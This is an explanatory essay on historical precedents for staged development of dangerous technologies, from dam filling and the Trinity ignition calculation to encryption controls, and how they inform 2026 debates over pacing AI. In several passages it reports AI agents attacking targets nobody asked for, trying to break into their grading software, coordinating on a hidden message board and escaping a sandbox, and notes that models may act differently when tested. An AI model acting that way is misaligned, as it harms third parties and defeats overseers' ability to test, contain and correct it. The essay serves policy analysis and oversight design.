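# Historical precedents for the staged development of dangerous technologies, and their use in debates over the pace of AI

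## Staged development and the dispute over the pace of AI

Staged development means advancing a technology in planned steps and using what is learned at each step to decide whether and how to take the next. Builders of nuclear reactors, moon rockets, engineered organisms, drugs and aircraft have all worked this way at some time, usually because nobody could calculate beforehand how the technology would behave at full scale, and a bad surprise at that scale would have killed people. In 2026 that history became part of an argument about how fast companies should make their artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable, and who, if anyone, should be able to hold them back.

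People debating the pace of AI often draw nuclear comparisons. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that builds better AI to a runaway chain reaction and concluded that the world must coordinate to slow down. John Strand, who owns a security firm, saw an "atomic arms race moment" in the same events when he spoke to TechRadar for its September 2026 feature, *Pacing The Frontier*. He was more pessimistic, saying that calls for a slowdown matter little while the United States and China both want to press on.

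### The parts of a stage

Filling the reservoir behind a new dam is a simple example of staged development. The dam carries its full load for the first time during this filling, and surveys cannot reveal everything about the rock underneath. Engineers therefore let the water rise a few metres and hold it there while instruments in and below the dam measure seepage, water pressure in the soil and movement of the structure. The designers have set written limits for these readings in advance. If the seepage stays under the limit and runs clear, the engineers let the water rise another few metres. If it runs muddy, the water may be eroding the dam from inside, so the engineer in charge opens the outlets and lowers the reservoir.

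That procedure has four parts: a step limited in size, a measurement, a stated condition for going on, and someone able to stop. None can substitute for another. If the first step is too large, the first bad reading may come only as the collapse happens. If nobody reads the instruments during a hold, the hold only delays the work. If the designers don't set the acceptable readings in advance, people under pressure to finish can talk themselves into accepting almost any number. And an engineer who sees muddy water can't respond without an outlet to open and the authority to open it.

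A gate is a point between two steps that the builders may pass only when the stated conditions hold. It can sit between two water levels, two sizes of drug trial or two generations of an AI model.

### Slowness, pacing, pauses and bans

Slowing down, pausing and stopping are different measures, though people in the AI debate often use the terms as if they were degrees of one thing. The example of the dam helps to distinguish them.

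Development is staged when measurements taken along the way could stop it, regardless of its speed. An owner who fills a reservoir slowly without ever checking a gauge learns nothing from the delay. A crew with good instruments may pass several checkpoints in a month, and its work is still staged because a reading could have stopped it.

Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did much to popularize the word. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The dam's owner paces the filling when he limits it to a set number of centimetres a day, with or without gates.

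A pause is a halt that the people who call it expect to end. One company can pause one project. A moratorium is a pause in which several parties agree to halt a defined class of work. A ban has no planned end, so work starts again only if whoever imposed the ban changes the rule.

Whether a pause or moratorium counts as staged development depends on what ends it. If a halt ends on a set date, its expiry doesn't show whether it is safe to continue. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how AI developers might respond to dangerous findings, describes a scheme in which pauses end only after safety work is done. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work. No one resumes until they have analysed the findings and put precautions in place.

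### Frontier models and recursive self-improvement

The argument is about frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. A model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts, through long training on text and other data, until the system can write, program or carry out tasks. Because its abilities come from training rather than from code written line by line, developers learn much of what a new model can do by testing it, which makes the comparison with a dam tempting.

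Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei describes it as a spectrum, in a passage that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, quotes in his reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). At one end are chores that AI has done for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future.

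If each generation of AI models helps produce the next one sooner, staged development will leave people less and less time to measure each step before the next begins. Filling a dam in stages doesn't pose this problem, because the water already behind the dam doesn't make the level rise faster.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Three years later, Amodei thought the idea had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, or deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree,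 so there was little in them to study. He thinks there is a great deal to study in the models of 2026.

The next large appeal came from employees of frontier AI companies, 1,171 of whom signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July 2026, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories a day after the statement came out and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, that each company and country was under pressure not to slow alone, and that the world lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools before they were needed, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

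Amodei went further on 12 September, in the essay that made pacing a political question. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that an equally ill-behaved swarm with the abilities he expected in six to twelve months could take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

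His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could.

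Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised the same access for evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews in *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*. The same article notes a condition in Amodei's essay, that the United States could safely slow only by as much as it led China. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports to protect that lead. Altman and Musk had endorsed pacing without publicly endorsing the measures against China.

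President Donald Trump rejected the idea within a day. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was speaking to reporters at his resort in Doonbeg. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by NDTV in *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. On 14 September he also dismissed the push for guardrails. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

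The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed tabloid, charged that the slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times's *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). TechRadar misattributed the phrase to Beijing. The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interest, in the wording of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A day later he added that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions on its own, and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, as Xinhua reported in *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had meanwhile called for a security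 barrier around AI and more supervision of data, algorithms and computing infrastructure, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). These statements suggest that the Chinese government also sees dangers in AI. On OhmyNews's reading, it objects to particular American companies deciding how fast AI may develop.

Some of what Amodei had asked for then happened voluntarily. In his second essay, he credits the White House with steps towards an incident hotline with China, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September while it worked on safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

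That second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It moved from a plan among companies to an outline for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a new model may help improve later ones. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first long phase of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) and was not a response to any incident.

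A delay of that kind shows how important the third and fourth parts of a stage are. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the developer blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. The post accepts that the company did postpone something, since it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay was probably real, but an outsider cannot tell what finding would have prolonged it.

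### The positions at the start of December 2026

Four broad positions have formed, though several of the people in them have moved during the year.

The first is to continue at full speed. Trump supports this, as does Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who wrote in a statement to Congress this week that "America must win the global AI competition", the Los Angeles Times reported in *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026). The main argument, which has a long history in arms control, is that a country that slows down gives its lead to a rival that does not. A second argument is that companies may seek rules for their own benefit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the large laboratories must not gain "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain, according to Hürriyet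 Daily News in *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times similarly accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". The suspicion is reasonable, since the companies calling for rules would be subject to them and would like to help write them. However, it concerns who should set the conditions, not whether conditions are necessary.

Supporters of full speed may still accept safeguards, and Bessent said in the same hearing that the administration was "solving for both innovation and safety". They reject a gate that could hold American companies back while Chinese ones continue. Their political position may be weakening. In September, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on AI. By 3 December, the Los Angeles Times was reporting that lawmakers in Washington and many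 states were drafting rules, after an election in which data centres had become a core issue for many voters.

Those who want to pace development include Amodei, Altman and many of the July signatories, but they do not all want the same thing. Amodei's proposals mainly concern time and inspection, while OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, which Altman wrote with the company's president Greg Brockman, concerns capability. As NDTV Profit summarised it, the proposal would limit how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people, let society relax those limits as confidence in safety grows, and require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. This is closer to staged development than anything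 else the companies have proposed, because it has limited steps, a measurement and a stated condition for proceeding. It is much less clear who would have the power to keep a company below a threshold. In the same post, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The AI Futures Project wants a pause followed by an international agreement. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. He would have development resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. An agreement would have serious drawbacks, some of which its advocates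 concede. Some useful AI would not be built, the United States would give up its lead, and secrets might leak through the inspections needed to verify the agreement.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if he ceased to believe the last of these. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that these reasons do not all apply to the same proposal. The first is an argument against a pause by America alone, but it is much weaker against one that also bound China. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that covered everybody. He suspects that Amodei would not, which would leave only the other two reasons to support his position.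 He also finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible.

Amodei and Lifland's underlying disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if used well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably unavoidable, while Amodei treats it as one step among several. A country with a modest lead could slow its own development to work on safety and still stay ahead if Amodei is right about the time, but it would lose its lead before finishing the work if Lifland is right. Neither man bases his estimate on a measurement that the other accepts.

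The last position is not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) at all. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, argues for this position and names the campaign group Control AI and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among a concerned minority who reject the assumption that somebody will build it regardless. Lifland also wants nobody to build AI that could threaten human existence until people know with high confidence how to do it safely. He expects that to take many years, so the pause he favors could last about as long as some proposed bans.

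## What a historical precedent can prove

People in the AI debate cite history for four purposes: to show that something is possible, to find a procedure worth copying, to warn, and to estimate how often something happens. Each purpose needs different evidence. For example, one well-documented case is enough to show that scientists can halt their own research, but it would take more than one to show that such halts usually work.

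### Four uses of a precedent

Showing that something is possible takes the least evidence. Nuclear history is enough to refute the assumption that countries always build a powerful weapon once they can. President John F. Kennedy warned in the 1960s that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research institute RAND, notes that dozens of countries have had the ability to make or acquire them but only ten have done so, and that South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. These cases show that countries can hold back, but not whether they are likely to do so with AI.

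Anyone who wants to copy a procedure must also know why it worked. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, was a precedent for regulating AI. The inspectors rely on physical material that they can measure. An AI agency would need something similar, perhaps specialised computer chips, and Vermeer thinks the nuclear model would be much less useful without it. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that governments chose the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. A government that copied the IAEA's design would therefore also copy political compromises made in the 1950s.

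A precedent can serve as a warning only if the cause of the failure is known and there is some reason to expect it again. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that such papers were disappearing from the *Physical Review*, concluded that fission weapons were a serious possibility, and pressed his government to act. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject could alert its rivals in the same way. This one case is enough reason to consider the danger, but it doesn't show that secrecy does more harm than good.

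A base rate is the share of similar cases in which something happened. To calculate one, a researcher needs a definition of success and a list of cases chosen without regard to how they ended. The list must also be reasonably long. If half of all voluntary research halts succeed, three halts picked at random will all fail one time in eight, so three failures would be weak evidence that halts seldom work. Historical cases are also rarely independent, because people in later cases have usually heard of the earlier ones.

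### Four tests of an analogy

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials reasoned about Vietnam in 1965. He argued that they used past events to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a response, and then to assess each option's morality, dangers and chances of success. An analogy could therefore shape a decision before anyone had compared the options.

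People who reason from precedent expect a new case to turn out like an old one because the two share a feature. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, a commentary from an Australian security institute, points out that this reasoning has the same weakness whether someone is choosing where to take a date or deciding whether to invade Iraq. The old outcome may have depended on something the new case lacks, as when a restaurant suited the last date only because that person liked noisy places.

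An analogy must share the feature that produced the outcome. Leo Gao compares AI that builds better AI to a runaway chain reaction. A runaway chain reaction does more than feed itself; it grows because each fission causes, on average, more than one other fission. His comparison holds only if each gain in AI ability speeds up the next gain enough to overcome whatever is making progress harder.

The cases must also not be picked for their outcome. A supporter of research moratoria can cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering after a voluntary halt, while an opponent can cite the gene-edited babies whose birth a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 despite earlier calls for restraint. Both examples are accurate, but each person could have started with a conclusion and looked for a case to support it. A fairer comparison would define a moratorium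 first and then include every case that fits the definition.

A third test is to state what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with keeping the number of nuclear states low has to estimate how many there would have been without it. Kennedy's figure is one possible estimate, but it was a worried president's guess, and some countries might have decided against the expense of nuclear weapons even without the treaty.

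Finally, anyone who draws a historical analogy must list the differences. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard made this part of a routine in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on how decision-makers use history. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the steps. Officials first write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody offers an analogy, they list the similarities and differences between then and now. If they could not find at least three of each, May advised further discussion. They also ask what new evidence would change a presumption, which is known as "Alexander's question". Amodei could answer it by saying what research result would convince him that making AI safe will take decades, and Lifland by saying what result would convince him that two years is enough.

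May's rule makes people look for differences but doesn't require them to judge which ones matter, so three trivial likenesses and three trivial differences would satisfy it. The list is most useful when someone asks, for each difference, whether the historical outcome would still have happened if that difference had been present.

Neustadt and May's best example of good practice is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped persuade him not to order one quickly. They considered and dropped parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. The Pearl Harbor analogy was a moral argument, so it required only that a surprise attack be wrong for the same reason in both cases, even if the results differed.

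A decision can also turn out well even though the analogy behind it was poor, so its success is not evidence that the analogy was sound. The New York Review of Books noted in its review that Neustadt and May criticised how Harry Truman decided to defend South Korea in 1950, although most people now approve of the decision.

### How the choice of comparison shapes policy

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, collected 55 comparisons people have made to AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023). People have called AI a brain, an alien, a tool, a weapon, a pollutant and the new electricity. Maas sorted the comparisons by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for or what side effects it has.

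Each comparison draws attention to some policies and away from others. If officials compare AI to a nuclear weapon, they will think about races between states and the spread of the technology. If they see it as an ordinary product, they will turn to product-safety law, which may do nothing about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. The Rockefeller Foundation similarly argues that calling for "a Food and Drug Administration for AI" emphasises some features of the technology and obscures others.

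The effect has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures than those who read about it as a "beast", but most people in both groups favoured law enforcement.

Maas writes that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable when the purpose is to notice neglected features of AI, but an analogy used to predict an outcome can be wrong, because the outcome may not happen. His practical advice, which applies in both cases, is to ask which features a comparison highlights, which it hides, what other comparison was available, and what each would imply for regulation.

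### Two comparative studies

Vermeer's RAND study compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people already wanted to borrow from how governments or scientists had managed them, and because they differ from one another. Choosing cases this way is good for examining current proposals, but it can't produce a base rate because it leaves out technologies that nobody now holds up as a model.

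Vermeer describes the four technologies by characteristics that affected attempts to govern them. A "dual use" technology has both civilian and military uses.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developers | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
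| Physical assets that can be controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the mid-1970s, and Vermeer cautions that the threat has changed since then.

His conclusions depend on what AI turns out to be like. If it is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, something like the nuclear system may suit it. If the risks are small, the looser arrangements of the internet may be enough. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the model of genetic engineering, in which researchers share norms and trusted institutions turn them into rules. He draws three general lessons: rules last when people still agree on the norms behind them, physical things are easier to control than information, and governments and private developers have to work together.

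He uses encryption as a cautionary case. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) feared that the spread of strong encryption would stop it from reading foreign communications. It tried to end public funding for the research and invoked arms-export rules against an academic conference. After a public outcry it negotiated with universities, and from 1979 they partly agreed on a limited security review. That agreement broke down as banks, shops and hospitals began to need encryption. A National Academies report in 1996 found that wider use would do more good than harm, and within a few years the government had dismantled most of the export controls. Determined users had obtained strong encryption despite the controls, and the weak versions made for export left security holes that engineers were still finding decades later.

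Vermeer attributes the controls' early success to agreement between the NSA and outside researchers, and their later failure to the loss of that agreement. But commercial demand was growing over the same period. It may have destroyed both the agreement and the controls, in which case better consultation might not have saved either. The case is therefore stronger evidence that software is hard to control than that consensus makes controls work.

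Vermeer also concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, and cites the 2023 pause letter, which many of its own signatories ignored. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement suggests that agreement among developers has since grown, but the positions of Trump and Huang show that it is still far from general.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, compares early nuclear research, recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) and the lie detector. It concludes that experts can't regulate themselves adequately, that people outside the research community must take part in oversight, and that reviews must be repeated as a technology and its uses change.

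During the war, a system under military control replaced Szilard's voluntary secrecy about nuclear research. After the war, US law made whole categories of nuclear information secret as soon as anyone produced it. The Soviet Union still built atomic and hydrogen bombs within a few years, partly through espionage. American officials also used classification against scientists who criticised them. The essay suggests that excessive secrecy may have accelerated the arms race. The evidence for this counterfactual claim is thin, since the Soviet government had strong reasons to build a bomb after Hiroshima regardless of what American journals printed.

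Accounts of Asilomar often omit how Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, regulated recombinant DNA research. In 1976 the city set up a board to examine the experiments. The board met twice a week through the autumn, heard from scientists and residents, and called for a biohazards committee and regular inspections beyond the federal requirements. The city council passed an ordinance in February 1977, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

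The essay credits public participation with building the trust that the industry needed. But several other cities also wrote their own rules, including Bloomington, Indiana, and Madison, Wisconsin, and neither of those two became a biotechnology center on Cambridge's scale. Harvard and MIT probably explain more of Cambridge's success than the ordinance does. Cambridge is still a useful precedent because it shows that a city can impose strict rules on a new technology and become a leader in it.

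The polygraph is the case without early oversight. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, developed his version in 1921. Courts largely rejected its results because scientists did not accept the method, but employers adopted it, and by 1983 they and other users outside the federal government were giving more than a million hiring tests a year. The essay treats this as unchecked growth, but it leaves out the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which barred most private employers from using lie detectors in hiring. Oversight therefore came late, more than sixty years after Larson developed his version.

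The essay also claims that voluntary moratoria have "rarely, if ever, proven sufficient". Only two of its cases involve an attempted moratorium, Szilard's and the biologists', since Larson never tried to hold his invention back. Two cases are too few to support "rarely", though they do show how a voluntary halt can break down or need reinforcement from outside.

### Presidents, chief executives and the power to decide alone

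In September 2026, War on the Rocks, a publication on national security, ran an article comparing nuclear weapons with AI. Part of it concerns who makes the decisive choice. The argument has five premises:

1. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch.
2. The head of a frontier AI company alone can decide to release a model.
3. Either decision could harm millions of people.
4. It is dangerous to give one person so much responsibility.
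5. The president operates under democratic checks, while AI executives do not.

The article concludes that governments should regulate the release of models instead of trusting companies' goodwill.

The premise about the president correctly describes American law, but the one about chief executives is too strong. A company's board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive, and governments can pressure the company. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he was back within five days. An AI executive has great power over a release, but that power differs in kind from a president's legal authority over a launch.

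The two decisions also differ in how they cause harm. A nuclear weapon kills people when it works as intended. A released model might help somebody build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, but that depends on what users do with it and how well its safeguards work. Nobody has yet used an AI model to kill millions of people. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that the public has downloaded. The premise about harm is therefore only possibly true of AI, and it is strongest for models that anyone can copy.

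Most people will find it plausible that relying on one person's judgement is dangerous, even without historical evidence, and the history of nuclear weapons adds little. A US president can order a nuclear attack alone, but none has done so since 1945. Neither have the leaders of nuclear states where more than one person must agree. Since the outcome has been the same under both arrangements, the record can't show that sharing the decision makes a launch less likely.

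The premise about democratic checks is partly right, since voters choose a president but not the head of OpenAI. But the article's examples of checks include impeachment and the 25th Amendment, which allows the vice-president and cabinet to remove a president's powers. Neither could work in the minutes available during a nuclear crisis, when the main check would be an officer's refusal to carry out an illegal order. Companies usually prepare a release for weeks or months, so slow institutions are better suited to checking an AI executive than a president.

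Another difference, which the comparison hides, is that only one person can order an American launch, whereas several companies could each release a dangerous model. Suppose there are five such companies, and each chief executive has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Requiring a second signature at one company would do little to prevent a release by the other four. This supports the article's call for rules that apply to every company, but the support rests on a difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

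The remaining argument is a modest one, that if releasing a model could cause mass harm, the decision shouldn't rest with one person who doesn't answer to the people at risk. The nuclear comparison makes that argument vivid, but it isn't evidence of which rules would work.

### Differences that recur

Critics of historical analogies for AI tend to cite the same differences between AI and earlier technologies. How much each difference matters depends on how the precedent is used.

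The most familiar difference is that private companies are developing AI, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. Poneman (2024) observes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are in the private sector. A procedure that relied on a government giving orders to its own laboratories would need new laws or contracts to work on companies. This difference matters less for precedents from genetic engineering, drugs and aircraft, where regulators have long dealt with private firms.

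AI models are also cheap to copy, because even a frontier model that was expensive to train is a file. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium because every bomb needs a certain amount of it. Controls on AI chips might limit who can train a model, but would do much less to stop someone from using a stolen one.

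AI has a weaker theoretical basis than many earlier technologies. Developers can't reliably calculate what a new model will be able to do, or explain afterwards why it behaved as it did. Vermeer also finds that accounts of AI catastrophe are less detailed than nuclear war plans and scenarios, whose detail made it easier for governments to agree on what they were trying to prevent. The Issues essay distinguishes technical complexity and unexplainable processes from corporate secrecy. A law requiring companies to open their records would address the secrecy, but researchers might still not understand the models.

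AI's general use makes it hard to decide where a gate should go, since the same model can help a student, a chemist and a criminal. AI Frontiers points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, while the strategic value of AI increases gradually. Röhrlich gives a good reason not to exaggerate this difference: most disputes over nuclear proliferation were about where peaceful activity ended and dangerous activity began, a line governments had to negotiate. Critics disagree even about which nuclear danger is the better comparison. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, prefers nuclear winter to nuclear war because it expects AI to disrupt society through uncertain chains of effects rather than all at once.

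The last difference, and the hardest to find in any earlier programme, is that an AI model may behave differently when someone tests it. A dam can surprise its engineers, but it can't detect a test and change its behaviour in response. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result would be weaker evidence of how it will behave after release. The Hugging Face attack involved a related problem. OpenAI had placed its agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from the internet. As War on the Rocks recounts, the agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found a way out to get information that would help them complete their task. Anyone who copies a testing procedure from engineering would therefore also have to check whether the system has noticed the test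 or interfered with it, which the original procedure never required.

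## Calculating the worst case before an irreversible test

Staged development depends on surviving a bad result at one step and learning from it before the next. An irreversible step is a test or release whose worst outcome nobody could undo or contain, so the builders have to judge it beforehand from theory, smaller experiments and calculation. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb thought for a time that they might be facing such a step. They could bring a quantity of uranium or plutonium towards a self-sustaining chain reaction a little at a time, but they had no way to heat a small patch of air to the temperature of a nuclear explosion and see whether it went on burning.

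### Teller's question

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer and about seven other physicists met at Berkeley to work out whether a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, was possible. Edward Teller was already considering a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse. He asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Two nitrogen nuclei might combine and then split into oxygen and carbon, and the energy released might heat more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned.

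Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, described what followed in a 1991 interview that Horgan later published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to visit his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, despite the repulsion between their electric charges, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer soon after he returned. At Los Alamos, Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who analyzed it in more detail.

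Bethe said that by the time of the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945, he had been completely certain it would not ignite the atmosphere. Other evidence from the period is mixed. Enrico Fermi took bets at the site on whether the air would catch fire, though his colleagues understood this as a joke. The flash lasted so much longer than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, expected that he briefly thought the air had caught fire. That October, Teller wrote to Fermi that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb and may have exaggerated the difference.

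Bethe's wording also became more definite over time. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", according to *Time*, and by 1976 he was writing that there was "no chance whatever". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the question and played down the earlier concern (Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

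### The energy balance in LA-602

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) places the report about six months before the test, which makes it look like a condition for going ahead. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, so some version of the argument probably existed before the test, but it is unclear how closely it resembled the later one.

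A fire spreads only if burning material heats its surroundings faster than they lose heat. The three physicists applied the same test to air. For each temperature, they calculated how much energy fusing nitrogen would produce and how much the hot air would lose. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the nuclei in collisions and give it off as radiation. This radiation escapes without heating the surrounding air because air is so transparent to it. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. The reaction dies out at any temperature where this factor is above 1.

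Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists overstated the danger wherever they were uncertain. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, which gave a cross section (the effective size of the target) of 2 barns. Experiments with neutrons striking nitrogen had found at most about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that each reaction released the largest plausible amount of usable energy, 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all of it stayed where the reaction produced it.

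Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees Celsius, more than 7,000 times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Horgan quotes Wellerstein as saying that the physicists found this minimum uncomfortably low.

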